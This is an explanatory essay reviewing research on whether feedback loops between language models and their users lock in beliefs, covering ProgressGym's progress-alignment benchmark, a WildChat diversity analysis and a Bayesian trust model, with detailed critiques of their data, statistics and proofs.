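# The Lock-in Hypothesis: whether feedback between language models and their users freezes beliefs

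## From value lock-in to progress alignment, 2024

Many people consult language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and developers then train new models on what those people write and prefer. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) predicts that this cycle will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs that opposing evidence will hardly shift. The paper is by Tianyi Qiu of Peking University, Zhonghao He of Cambridge, Tejasveer Chugh of Stanford and Max Kleiman-Weiner of the University of Washington. They first presented the work at Bi-Align, a workshop of the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), and published the full paper that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

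The feedback loop has four steps: (1) a model learns people's beliefs from their writing and from their judgements of its answers; (2) it repeats those beliefs to its users, who become more confident of them; (3) the users' writing and judgements carry the reinforced beliefs into the data for the next model; (4) the next model learns them and passes them on again. Suppose that most parents believe sugar makes children hyperactive. A parent who asks a chatbot about birthday cake gets that belief back in the tone of a neutral expert, and repeats it on a parenting forum. The next model's training data then contains the belief on more pages and with fewer doubts around it, although nobody has tested it in the meantime.

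Lock-in here means a state in which a set of beliefs or values is dominant and persistent, and alternatives have dwindled or vanished. The danger is locking in a false belief, such as geocentrism, or, where there is no fact of the matter, a harmful one, such as the acceptance of slavery. Step (1) depends heavily on preference learning, which means training a model on people's judgements of its answers. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

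Recommender systems, which pick videos or posts for each user, may create a similar loop by showing people views they already like, though reviews of the evidence are inconclusive. Recommenders tailor their choices to the individual, but a language model learns mostly from all its users together, so any echo chamber would include all of them. The hypothesis also differs from model collapse, in which models degrade because developers train them on other models' output. In the lock-in loop, the change passes through people, whose opinions shift between rounds of training.

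### The case for progress alignment

A year before the 2025 paper, *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) described the risk of "value lock-in" and proposed a remedy. It argues that raters judge answers by the moral standards of their time, and that RLHF trains a model to satisfy them, so the model picks up the moral errors they don't notice. Raters in a slave-holding society would have preferred answers that accept slavery, and training would have rewarded those answers. People then use such a model as an assistant, a teacher or an author, and experiments have found that writing with an opinionated model shifts people's views.

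Historically, moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery, has worked against this kind of entrenchment. Progress alignment is a proposal to reproduce that mechanism in AI training, using methods that learn how human morality changes and improves as well as what people value now.

Qiu put the stakes much higher in *Moral Progress in AI to Prevent Premature Value Lock-in*, a 2024 application on the funding site Manifund, calling permanent lock-in an existential risk in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's original sense, which covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. Qiu argued that lock-in would be premature because people are still confused about foundational questions such as consciousness, and that it could happen with the language models of 2024, given how many social roles they might fill. Qiu counted fewer than three full-time AI safety researchers working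 on the problem. The application sought money for computing, contests and possibly experiments with human subjects, but raised nothing. Its weakest premise is that lock-in would be permanent, because evidence that models sway opinion falls far short of showing that a society could never change its mind again.

Lock-in could happen even if models are retrained often to keep up with their users' values. Qiu's application explicitly includes repeated RLHF among the methods that could lead to lock-in. *ProgressGym* explains that a model that follows current opinion still reinforces it. People who might have changed their minds keep hearing the views they held when the model was last updated.

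A later model from Google DeepMind makes the point in numbers. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, give each simulated user a personal assistant. Let V be the user's values, M the assistant's picture of them, and E the values that would suit present conditions. At each step M moves a fraction λ of the way towards V, while V moves a fraction α towards M and a fraction w towards E. Leave out random noise and the influence of neighbours, and let E drift at a steady speed v. Once the system settles, M trails V by v/λ, and the user trails the environment by

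(v/w) × (1 + α/λ).

Without the assistant, the lag would be v/w. If α equals λ, the assistant doubles it. Faster updating reduces the extra lag but does not remove it. Even at λ = 1, where the assistant copies its user's values anew at every step, the lag is 1 + α times as large as it would be without the assistant, because the copy is one step old. The result assumes that assistants pull users towards their own past values, and that users ought to move towards E.

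### Nine centuries as a test bed

Qiu and colleagues formulate progress alignment as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard formalism for an agent that acts in a world it cannot fully see. The hidden state is what people currently value. The AI system observes it imperfectly, through evidence such as answers to questions or choices between two responses. Its actions are what it presents to people, which may change what they value. A utility function scores the whole course of events for progress. The slides for *ProgressGym*, a project by Peking University's PKU-Alignment team, define this score as some measure of moral progress, but add "but what exactly?" and leave the measure unspecified in that definition.

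For a working answer, the team turned to historical text, collecting 38 GB (about 1.8 million documents) dated 1221 to 2022 from Project Gutenberg, the Internet Archive, Early English Books Online and a collection of legal texts called Pile of Law. They then further trained two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on the texts of one century at a time. This produced 18 models, two for each of nine centuries. The models stand in for the people of their periods, and each century is one time step.

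To compare values across models, Qiu and colleagues asked each one thousands of moral questions and condensed its answers into 19 numbers. Five concern basic rules such as "Do not kill", five concern social rules such as keeping promises and obeying the law, and five measure how much weight the model gives to care, fairness, group loyalty, authority and purity. The last four record an inclination towards traditional, modern, post-modern or "integrated" worldviews. They measured how close two models are by the cosine similarity of their lists, which equals 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.

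There are three tasks:

- **Follow.** The AI system sees the preferences of each century in turn and has to match them. The score adds up its closeness to each century's historical model, with a maximum of 8.
- **Predict.** The system sees the same preferences but earns more for closeness to later centuries. For each century, the score takes the best match with that century or any later one, and adds up the results. A match with the last century counts in every term, a match with the thirteenth only in the first. The maximum is 45.
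- **Coevolve.** Here the simulated people change too. At every step the team trains the human stand-in on the answers of the next century's model, which represents the push of history, and then on the answers of the AI system. The score uses the Predict formula, but for the values of the simulated people.

Coevolve is the task closest to the lock-in hypothesis. The main text describes influence in both directions, but in the appendix's pseudocode the AI system learns from each century's original historical model, not from the stand-in it has already influenced. If the code that produced the scores does the same, the feedback loop was incomplete, because the AI never learned from the beliefs it had reinforced.

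### Extrapolating a preference

The team tried two families of methods. Lifelong algorithms repeat ordinary preference learning in every century. Extrapolative algorithms forecast the preferences of a future century and then train the model on the forecast.

The forecast works question by question. One item asks whether being a team player is more important than expressing oneself. Write +1 if a century's model prefers "disagree" and −1 if it prefers "agree". First-order extrapolation continues a straight line:

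next = 2 × now − previous.

If the previous century agreed (−1) and the present one disagrees (+1), the forecast is 2 × 1 − (−1) = 3. The team then includes the pair of answers three times in the training data, out of a maximum of five, with "disagree" as the preferred answer.

Second-order extrapolation fits a curve through three centuries, and the version the team tested forecasts two steps ahead. The formula in the paper's appendix gives 6 × now − 8 × previous + 3 × the century before that. This can give odd forecasts. If a society changed its view one century ago and has held the new one since (−1, +1, +1), the forecast is −5, which is far past the old view. The main text defines the order of extrapolation one degree lower, which would make the forecast +1, or no change.

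The experiments used only the 8-billion-parameter models. They paired each method with RLHF and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a reward model. Follow and Predict each had two variants, one that builds on the previous century's model and one that restarts from the original model each time. The table gives the better score.

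| Training | Method | Follow (max. 8) | Predict (max. 45) | Coevolve (max. 45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Lifelong | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| DPO | First-order extrapolation | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| DPO | Second-order extrapolation | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |
| RLHF | Lifelong | 4.28 | 23.25 | 38.65 |
| RLHF | First-order extrapolation | 6.24 | 27.16 | failed |
| RLHF | Second-order extrapolation | 6.75 | 29.49 | failed |

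With DPO, plain lifelong training did best on Follow and on Predict, the task designed to reward foresight. Second-order extrapolation came first on Coevolve, 2.3 points ahead of lifelong DPO but only 0.3 ahead of lifelong RLHF. With RLHF, second-order extrapolation led on Follow and Predict. Some of the RLHF differences may have little to do with values, because repeated training sometimes destroyed a model's ability to follow instructions, and rounds without usable answers counted as zero. Qiu and colleagues report no error bars and no score for a model that never updates, which would show how much of each total is due to the similarity between centuries. They call the results "merely exploratory and far from conclusive". The results support the claim that such methods can be built and scored, but whether forecasting values protects anyone from lock-in remains open.

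The paper argues that extrapolation removes the locking effect because the model works from a forecast of what people would have come to value without the model's influence. But the forecast uses observed preferences, and in deployment those would come from people whom earlier models had already influenced. If opinion has stopped moving, every formula above returns the present opinion (2 × 1 − 1 = 1), so extrapolation can prolong a trend but cannot restart one.

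### Whose progress?

The most serious objection to Predict and Coevolve is that they reward closeness to later centuries, and so treat whatever came later as better. A century in which cruelty became more acceptable would count as an advance if the change lasted through the following centuries. There is also no second human history to compare with the first.

Qiu and colleagues reply that their approach is strictly value-neutral and assumes nothing in advance about the direction of progress. Because the direction comes from the texts, this answers the objection that a few researchers would write their own morality into everyone's models. It does not answer the objection that history may be a poor guide, and "later is better" is itself a moral assumption. The questionnaire is not quite neutral either, because its formal definition counts the probability of the "progressively-inclined" option,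 and somebody had to decide which option that was. The label does not set the target, since the scores compare models with one another, but it shows how hard it is to avoid such judgements.

Philosophers have no agreed standard to replace it. Ruiz (2026), in *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, describes the dominant view as holding that morality advances by extending concern to more beings, and proposes a pluralist account instead. *Bounded Morality* (2026) defines moral progress as better performance on a fixed moral objective with fixed resources, and recommends increasing an AI system's capacity for moral reasoning rather than having it learn human morality. This conflicts with ProgressGym's mainly data-driven approach, although the ProgressGym team had also outlined something similar to what *Bounded Morality* recommends. Extrapolation can only strengthen or weaken answers to questions already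 asked, while much moral progress seems to have come from new concepts. ProgressGym acknowledges this as a foundational problem and suggests that AI systems might help with moral philosophy.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more general criticism, that optimizing towards any fixed formal representation of values is insufficient for robust alignment, partly because no consistent formal object can fully capture plural human values. Progress alignment gives up the fixed set of values but keeps a fixed formula for progress, and the argument seems to apply to that formula too.

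Other adaptive methods have the same problem. Tomašev and colleagues weaken the assistant's influence on its user whenever the user lags behind changes in the environment, and in their simulations this frees users from outdated values. They concede that their model cannot distinguish a beneficial shift from a harmful one, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that a strong anchor to past preferences might protect people when the shift is harmful. A method for escaping lock-in needs a way to recognise when the old values were better, and neither project has one.

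The historical evidence is also limited. By the team's count, 99.94% of the material is in English. Legal texts make up roughly two thirds of it by length, and all of them date from 1710 or later. The only source for the years before 1473 is Project Gutenberg, which contributed 3,130 documents across all periods. A modern language model then cleaned the texts and was instructed to translate old English and foreign languages into modern English. So the "thirteenth century" model in these experiments is a Llama model that had already learned from the modern internet and was then trained further on a small selection of works in present-day wording.

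The larger thirteenth-century model explains that in many monarchies the King is "often considered to be appointed by God", which sounds like an encyclopedia rather than a medieval subject. ProgressGym acknowledges that its historical models have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values, and the researchers trained a second set in the hope of improving on this. Better data could repair these faults, but it could not repair the choice of history as the standard. Qiu's funding application lists two ways the project could fail, that AI companies ignore the work and that the technical path proves wrong, but it does not mention the possibility of succeeding in the wrong moral direction.

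### From the remedy back to the diagnosis

In 2025 Qiu and a largely new group of co-authors returned to the question of whether the problem exists. *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (He, Qiu et al., 2025), a position paper for the same ICLR workshop, described AI as a producer, mediator and receiver of information. It argued that the way developers build AI systems has hidden influences on people's ideas, that social dynamics could amplify these influences to a dangerous degree, and that early intervention may still reverse the outcome.

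*The Lock-in Hypothesis* cites *ProgressGym* as one of three sources for its notion of lock-in, and extends the concern from moral values to beliefs in general, including factual ones. This makes the problem easier to study, because factual beliefs can be plainly wrong. Qiu, He and colleagues also call for technical and political measures against lock-in, and criticize current alignment methods for treating human feedback as something the model cannot influence. But they do not test any progress alignment method in their mathematical model, in their simulations or on their usage data. Evidence for the hypothesis would strengthen the case for finding a remedy, but would not show that progress alignment works. According to the workshop abstract by Qiu and colleagues, an observed loss of diversity in real ChatGPT conversations prompted the new study.

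## What ChatGPT conversations showed

Qiu and colleagues had observed a loss of diversity, and for the full paper they tested for it statistically. This test is the only part of the work that draws on how people use a chatbot. If their first observations came from the same dataset as the test, they used the same conversations to form the hypothesis and to support it, and the result needs to be repeated on new data.

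That dataset, WildChat, comes from a free ChatGPT site that its creators ran on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *WildChat* (2024), users got free access in return for agreeing to the anonymous collection of their transcripts. Qiu and colleagues count 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over 12 months, with a four-month gap in the GPT-4 data. Users could choose between GPT-3.5-turbo and the more capable GPT-4, and newer versions of both replaced older ones during the year. The team discarded 97,809 conversations that opened with the same 75 characters as more than 75 others, because most of these came from people using the site to power their own software for free.

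"The Lock-in Hypothesis" tests the predictions that the concepts in users' messages become less diverse over time, and that the diversity trend turns abruptly downward when a new version of the model, trained on newer human data, replaces the old one. The paper treats diversity loss as an early sign of lock-in, partly because it appeared before full lock-in in its simulations. The second prediction is a better test of the feedback loop, since people's topics could narrow for many reasons unrelated to retraining.

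### Measuring diversity

Qiu and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, to list the concepts that each conversation mentions or implies. They converted each concept into 256 numbers that represent its meaning, then used a clustering algorithm to arrange all 5,446,744 concepts in a tree. The tree has specific concepts at the tips, broader clusters above them, and a root that contains everything. They then used GPT-4o-mini to pick out the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion, and most of the analysis uses only these value-laden concepts.

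Their main measure is lineage diversity. Let T be the number of concepts in the tree. For any two concepts, climb the tree from both until the paths meet, and let S be the number of concepts below the meeting point. Close relatives meet low in the tree, where S is small, while unrelated concepts meet only at the root, where S = T. Lineage diversity is

D = 1 − log(average of T/S) / log T,

where the average runs over random pairs of concepts from the messages. It equals 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are all identical.

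A collection in which nearly all pairs are unrelated can score lower than one in which every pair is loosely related. An imaginary tree of 1,000,000 concepts shows this (the numbers are illustrative and not from the paper). If every pair meets in a cluster of 1,000, then T/S is always 1,000 and D = 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. If instead 99% of pairs are completely unrelated and 1% are identical, each identical pair has S = 1 and T/S = 1,000,000. The average T/S is then about 10,000, and D = 1 − 4/6, or about 0.33.

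A few repeated concepts therefore have a large effect on the score. If one concept makes up a tenth of all mentions, two random draws will both pick it 1% of the time, which is enough to produce the 0.33. A fall in the score may mean that people's concerns have narrowed in general, or only that many people asked about the same election. Keeping only value-laden concepts makes the problem worse, because one subject can more easily dominate a smaller pool.

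Repeated prompts have the same effect. In WildChat, diversity among GPT-3.5-turbo users fell over the year when the team included every message, but rose when they removed templated conversations.

Qiu and colleagues also tried three other measures:

- **Depth diversity** records how high in the tree random pairs meet, taking account of both the size of the cluster and its distance from the root. The team developed it separately and abandoned it as the main measure because it was hard to interpret.
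- **Topic entropy** divides the tree into topics, each with at most 1% of all concepts, and measures how evenly the messages spread over them.
- **Jaccard distance** compares pairs of conversations and rises as they have fewer topics in common.

The last two ignore how closely topics are related, so the team treats them as secondary.

### Three version switches

The evidence on the overall trend is mixed. The diversity of value-laden concepts fell significantly over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose significantly in those with GPT-3.5-turbo. Across all six combinations of measure and filter, diversity in GPT-3.5-turbo conversations rose significantly in three and fell significantly in two. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have used the two models for different tasks, but concede that this would not explain such a large difference in value-laden topics. They also think that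 diversity may rise as users discover more uses for a chatbot.

"The Lock-in Hypothesis" tests the effect of new versions with a regression kink design, which looks for a sudden change in the slope of a trend at a known date. It fits one curve to the diversity scores from before the day the site switched versions and another to those from after it, then tests whether the slopes differ where the curves meet. Most other influences, such as users' growing experience, change gradually and should bend the trend slowly, so a sharp bend on the day of a switch suggests that the switch caused it.

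The data allowed three such tests, and the trend in the main measure turned significantly downward in all of them. The results were weakest for the switch to GPT-3.5-turbo-0125, where only two of the six combinations showed a significant downturn and the result for topic entropy was in the opposite direction.

The team then followed the most active 1% of users individually. They used a regression to test whether a person's diversity was lower after each additional version switch, controlling for the person's identity, the date, the language, the length of conversations and other factors. All six estimates were negative, but only two were statistically significant. The estimate for the main measure, based on 181 users, just missed significance at the usual 0.05 threshold.

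| Measure | Trend at the switch to GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 | Per-user effect of a version switch |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage diversity, value-laden (main) | Down, p < 0.05 | Down, p = 0.07 |
| Lineage diversity, all messages | Down, p < 0.05 | Down, p = 0.50 |
| Lineage diversity, templates removed | Down, p = 0.15 | Down, p = 0.35 |
| Depth diversity, value-laden | Down, p = 0.41 | Down, p = 0.98 |
| Topic entropy, value-laden | Up, p = 0.06 | Down, p = 0.035 |
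| Jaccard distance, value-laden | Down, p = 0.63 | Down, p = 0.030 |

The six negative estimates are weaker evidence than they appear, because all the measures are calculated from overlapping sets of conversations. The two significant estimates come from measures that the team considers secondary, and the estimate for depth diversity is practically zero.

### From a kink to a loop

In the published abstract, Qiu and colleagues report "sudden but sustained drops in diversity" after new versions. Their summary for lay readers makes a stronger claim, placing the drops "immediately following" each release. But a trend can have a kink without a sudden drop. If the score falls by 0.001 a week before a switch and by 0.003 a week afterwards, the trend has a clear kink, but nothing drops on the day of the switch. The per-user regression comes closer to testing for a drop, since it compares levels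 of diversity before and after each switch, but its main result is not significant.

"Sustained" is also too strong a word for two of the three switches. Both involve versions from January 2024, and Ai2, the research institute that publishes WildChat, says the data ends on 30 April 2024, so at most about three months of conversations followed either switch. The two switches also happened within the same few months, so a single event, such as a wave of new visitors to the site, could have affected both.

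The third version, GPT-3.5-turbo-0613, dates from June 2023, when many schools and universities finish their year. Students may well have left the site around then, and would have done so suddenly. Qiu and colleagues answer one rival explanation, that users moved to competitors such as Anthropic, by noting that competitors' releases did not coincide with these updates. They accept that the method is vulnerable to other changes over time, and call the results "early-stage evidence" that should not be treated as definitive. They do not report running the same test on dates with no version switch, which would be a useful check on how often it finds a kink anyway.

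Even if new versions did cause the kinks, they could have done so without a feedback loop. A version that refuses more political questions, or writes better fiction, will change what people ask for. In WildChat itself, *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) also found that people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began to experiment with their phrasing again. Qiu and colleagues argue that the per-user regression rules out a brief rush to try new uses because it measures a lasting effect, but a lasting change in what the model does well could also produce such an effect.

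The WildChat analysis also tracks the topics people discuss rather than their beliefs about them. One example in the team's instructions for extracting concepts is a user who asks what "reality shifting" is and whether any government has studied it. The explicit concepts are "reality shifting" and "government", whether the user is a believer or a sceptic. A request for arguments in favour of the death penalty yields much the same concepts as a request for arguments against it. A population could come to agree completely about the death penalty without any change in its lineage diversity, or discuss fewer subjects while disagreeing more about each of them. The hypothesis concerns false beliefs that resist evidence, but the analysis does not measure whether anyone's belief was false or became harder to change.

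### What the new versions had learned

The argument requires each new version to have been trained on more recent human data than the one before. Some of this information is public for these models. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service models*, a guide for customers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft, lists when each version's training data ends.

| Version switch | Training data of old version up to | Training data of new version up to |
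|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0301 to 0613 | September 2021 | September 2021 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 to 0125 | September 2021 | September 2021 |
| GPT-4-1106-preview to 0125-preview | April 2023 | December 2023 |

OpenAI's *Models* (2024) gives the same dates for the versions it covers, and a later page, OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo*, still lists 1 September 2021 as the cutoff. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If these dates are right, the GPT-3.5-turbo versions could not have learned from anything people wrote under ChatGPT's influence, and neither switch brought in newer text.

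The most damaging problem for the analysis is that the trend turned down at both GPT-3.5-turbo switches, even though the documented training data had not changed. If these downturns are real, something other than newer text probably caused them, and it could also have caused the downturn at the GPT-4 switch.

The listed dates may describe only the text from which a model gets its general knowledge. If OpenAI later added more recent human judgements through preference learning, the argument could still hold. That would fit the hypothesis, which gives preference learning a large role, and Qiu and colleagues word their prediction to cover both stages of training. But neither company's documentation mentions newer preference data for these versions, so the argument requires an assumption about two of the three switches. Only GPT-4-0125-preview clearly meets the requirement, and a single switch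 cannot separate the effect of newer data from that of a different model.

OpenAI probably never trained its models on the WildChat messages, which would leave them outside the feedback loop. The WildChat site used OpenAI's programming interface (API), and OpenAI stated that from 1 March 2023 it would not train on data sent through the API unless the customer opted in. This rule did not apply to ChatGPT, OpenAI's own consumer service. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI may not have trained on these conversations, but argue that this doesn't matter as long as WildChat's users behave roughly like GPT users in general.

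### Who was using the site

WildChat's users do not seem to be typical chatbot users, although Qiu and colleagues describe the dataset as free of self-selection bias. Ai2 warns that the site used to collect the conversations mainly attracted developers and people connected with the IT sector, and that anonymity may have encouraged conversations they would have avoided elsewhere. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) conclude that WildChat does not represent typical use. They compared a larger release of the dataset with the records of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot over six months in 2024. Among the least active users, programming made up 14.5% of conversations on WildChat and 5.1% on Copilot, while creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%. WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users, and a large share of WildChat's traffic came from automated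 requests.

They also found that Copilot users as a group changed a good deal over the six months, but individuals changed very little. Newcomers with different habits accounted for most of the difference. The kink tests pool everyone's messages, so they cannot distinguish a narrowing of people's interests from a change in who was using the service. WildChat's mix of uses did change. Hicke and Tomlinson report that requests to generate text grew from 22.8% to 55.3% of the total between the start of the data and August 2024, while simple factual questions fell from 32.2% to 16.6%.

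In principle, the per-user regression avoids this problem because it compares people with themselves. But WildChat identifies a user only by an encoded internet address, which several people may share. Hicke and Tomlinson removed every address with more than 161 conversations as a likely shared network. Qiu and colleagues selected the most active 1% of users, so they may have kept some addresses that are least likely to belong to one person.

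To test whether individuals narrow their use over time, Hicke and Tomlinson divided each person's history into quarters and counted the kinds of task and subject in each. Copilot users covered 10 to 30% fewer in the last quarter than in the first. On WildChat, less active users covered more, and the most active showed no significant change. In an exploratory analysis, Qiu and colleagues also found rising diversity among light users, but falling diversity among heavy ones. They suspect that people who find the chatbot unhelpful soon leave, which would distort the pattern for light users. A simple explanation for the narrowing on Copilot is that people try a new tool on many things and then keep using it for the few where it helps.

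Zhu and colleagues studied users' habits more closely in 139,535 WildChat sessions from 7,955 users, separating what people asked for from how they phrased it. Regular users kept making new kinds of request at a steady rate, about two for every three sessions. But within about five sessions, the average user had settled on two to four ways of phrasing requests and rarely added another. This convergence largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of each user's sessions, so it reflects a real change over time.

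Different users' phrasing did not become more alike over time. The average distance between users stayed at about 0.156, on a scale where 0 means identical, compared with 0.08 to 0.11 between one person's successive sessions. This is weak evidence against the lock-in hypothesis, since a collective echo chamber should draw people together. The evidence is weak because the comparison measures phrasing rather than opinions, and tracks users by their number of sessions rather than by calendar date.

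There is better evidence outside chat logs that language models affect how people express themselves. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, cite studies that found vocabulary typical of language models spreading in academic writing and podcasts. This supports the half of the loop that runs from models to people, though picking up a word is very different from adopting a belief. They say the other half, in which more uniform human output becomes training data for the next models, "remains unstudied". They add that AI advice could also increase diversity, for example by giving people information they could not otherwise get.

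Qiu and colleagues say that AI companies are best placed to find out, because they can randomly assign users to different versions of a chatbot and follow them for longer. Outside researchers could do something similar with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Such an experiment would rule out most of the rival explanations for the kinks, but researchers would still have to ask people what they believe.

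## The mathematical model of repeated belief

Chat logs record what people ask about but not how sure they are, so Qiu and colleagues also built a mathematical model in which every agent has an explicit belief and a degree of confidence in it. In this model, a group that keeps receiving good evidence can still stop learning from it.

### Private and aggregate beliefs

Suppose N agents, which may be people or AI systems, each estimate the same unknown number μ. In each round, every agent takes one noisy reading of μ, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ².

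An agent's private belief is the average of its own readings. The precision of this belief, which is one divided by its variance, is t/σ² after t rounds. If σ² is 1, each reading adds one unit of precision. The agent also has an aggregate belief, which combines its private belief with what others tell it. Agents see only each other's aggregate beliefs, so they cannot tell how much of a reported belief comes from new readings and how much from what other agents have reported.

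Let m and p be the mean and precision of agent i's private belief, including the latest reading, and let v and q be the mean and precision of an aggregate belief. Each round, agent i calculates

new qᵢ = p + sum over j of (wᵢⱼ × old qⱼ)

new vᵢ = [p × m + sum over j of (wᵢⱼ × old qⱼ × old vⱼ)] / new qᵢ.

This is Bayes' theorem for independent, normally distributed sources. The precisions add, and each source counts in proportion to its precision. The weights wᵢⱼ form the trust matrix. Agent i ignores agent j when wᵢⱼ is 0 and accepts j's stated precision in full when it is 1. A weight between 0 and 1 discounts that precision, and a weight above 1 raises it beyond what j states.

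For one AI and N − 1 users, the AI gives each user weight a, which represents the strength of preference learning, and each user gives the AI weight b. Users do not talk to each other. With three users, the matrix is:

| Listener | AI | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0 | a | a | a |
| User 1 | b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User 2 | b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User 3 | b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Agents count the same evidence twice only when trust runs both ways, because they rebuild their aggregate beliefs each round from their own readings and the latest reports. For example, with 100 users and a and b both 0.2, the AI discounts one user's reported precision of 10 to 2. In the next round, that user hears their own opinion back from the AI and adds 0.4 as if it were independent support. The other 99 users also add 0.4 each. The AI then discounts each 0.4 to 0.08 and adds up all 100, so the original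 2 units have become 8 in two rounds without any new reading.

Qiu and colleagues argue that both sides make this mistake in practice, because developers treat human feedback as independent of the model and users see a chatbot as an objective third party.

### The threshold

The main theorem depends on the spectral radius of the trust matrix, which is the long-run factor by which each round multiplies the confidence already in circulation. Below 1, the echoes die out and every agent's belief converges to μ. Above 1, they grow, and at least one agent never gets there. For one AI and N − 1 users, the spectral radius is √((N − 1)ab), so beliefs lock in when

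(N − 1)ab > 1.

With N = 101, trust of 0.1 in each direction sits exactly on the threshold, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. At 0.2 the product is 4 and the spectral radius is 2, so confidence roughly doubles every round. Working through the update rules from the first round gives these figures, which count the AI as taking readings too, as the general equations do:

| Round | Readings taken by everyone so far | A user's private precision | A user's aggregate precision | The AI's aggregate precision |
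|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 505 | 5 | 35 | 273 |
| 10 | 1,010 | 10 | 1,019 | 12,206 |
| 20 | 2,020 | 20 | 1,048,567 | 12,582,760 |

By round 10, a user's confidence happens to match the level that all the existing evidence would justify. By round 20, it is about 500 times too high, and a further reading moves the user's belief about a millionth of the way toward that reading.

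Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations at each of three values of (N − 1)ab. At 0.9, beliefs converged towards the truth. At 1.0 they still tended towards it, but with too much confidence. At 1.1, every run settled on a false value.

### Gaps in the proofs

The theorem is wrong as printed because its formula uses the private mean, the plain average of an agent's own readings, which converges to μ whatever other agents say. The proof uses the aggregate mean, so changing one symbol in the formula gives the intended claim.

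The theorem is also wrong that no agent reaches the truth if the spectral radius exceeds 1 and the matrix is invertible. A counterexample is two pairs of agents with no contact between the pairs. Members of the first pair give each other weight 2, and members of the second give each other weight 0.5. The matrix for all four is invertible and has spectral radius 2, yet the second pair learns μ. Instead of invertibility, the claim requires that influence can travel from every agent to every other. A network with one AI connected to all users meets this condition, so the threshold for human-AI interaction still holds. The proof also contains an algebra error that makes the influence of later evidence fade too quickly, but the error doesn't affect the conclusion.

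An appendix extends the result to trust that changes slowly over time. The extension assumes primitive matrices, meaning that some power of the matrix has only positive entries. But Qiu and colleagues also apply it to the one-AI matrix, which is not primitive because a user's report reaches only the AI after an odd number of rounds and only users after an even number.

Following the AI alone, two rounds at a time, repairs the gap. Over two rounds, repetition multiplies the AI's precision by the sum, over all users, of the AI's trust in each user times that user's trust in the AI. If this sum stays above 1 by a fixed margin, confidence grows exponentially while evidence grows linearly, and lock-in follows as before. The same calculation shows that odd and even rounds form two separate chains, so each agent's belief ends up alternating between two nearby values. If the AI also gave some weight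 to its own previous belief, the chains would merge and the matrix would be primitive.

### How false is a frozen belief?

Under the theorem, a locked-in group has zero probability of reaching the exact truth. A normally distributed estimate has zero probability of equaling any exact number, so the group's belief can be "false" in this sense and still be very accurate. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* does not calculate the size of the error, but it is easy to work out in a simple case.

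Take a single agent that hears its own aggregate belief back every round and gives it a weight r above 1. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the errors of its readings, each with variance 1. Every round, the agent adds all its readings so far to a total that it has just multiplied by r. Readings that enter one round later therefore end up with 1/r times the weight. Since the weights must add up to 1, the final error is

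(r − 1) × (x₁/r + x₂/r² + x₃/r³ + …),

and its variance is

(r − 1)² × (1/r² + 1/r⁴ + 1/r⁶ + …) = (r − 1)/(r + 1).

At r = 2 the variance is 1/3, so the frozen belief is as accurate as the average of three readings. The paper's runs at 1.1 had a spectral radius of √1.1, or about 1.05. A single agent with r equal to that radius would freeze on a belief as accurate as the average of 42 readings. An agent near the threshold is therefore far too confident, but its belief is close to the truth.

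Having many users makes the frozen belief even more accurate, because their errors partly cancel. In the example with 100 users and trust of 0.2, the two alternating values are as accurate as the averages of about 135 and 194 readings. The group could have reached that accuracy within about two rounds by pooling its readings perfectly. A user working alone would need at least 135 rounds to do as well, but would keep improving after that.

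The error matters even less if people only need to choose between two options. Suppose they want to know whether μ is positive, and μ is one standard deviation of a reading above zero. A single reading gives the wrong answer 16% of the time, while the frozen belief of an agent with r = 2 is wrong about 4% of the time.

These reassuring numbers depend on errors being independent. Parents who believe that sugar makes children hyperactive share the same error, and pooling their opinions does not remove it. If the early readings were all wrong in the same direction, the group's belief would freeze near that error before later evidence could correct it. The model leaves out this case, which best fits the hypothesis's own examples, such as geocentrism. The model is much better at explaining why a group might stop learning than why it would settle on a serious falsehood.

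### How much trust is realistic?

Qiu and colleagues call the threshold "a relatively weak condition", because with 101 agents it requires only that each side discount the other's stated belief by less than a factor of ten. Whether the condition is weak depends heavily on how the AI combines its users' beliefs. If it adds up their precisions in full, a is 1 and lock-in requires b to exceed only 0.01. If it averages them, a is 1/(N − 1), the product reduces to b, and lock-in requires b above 1 however many users there are. Users would then have to treat the AI's belief as more precise than the AI states it to be. Adding is right when users' beliefs are independent, while averaging makes more sense when users all repeat the same thing. The paper does not derive a from any training method, so we cannot tell from the model which side of the threshold real chatbots fall on.

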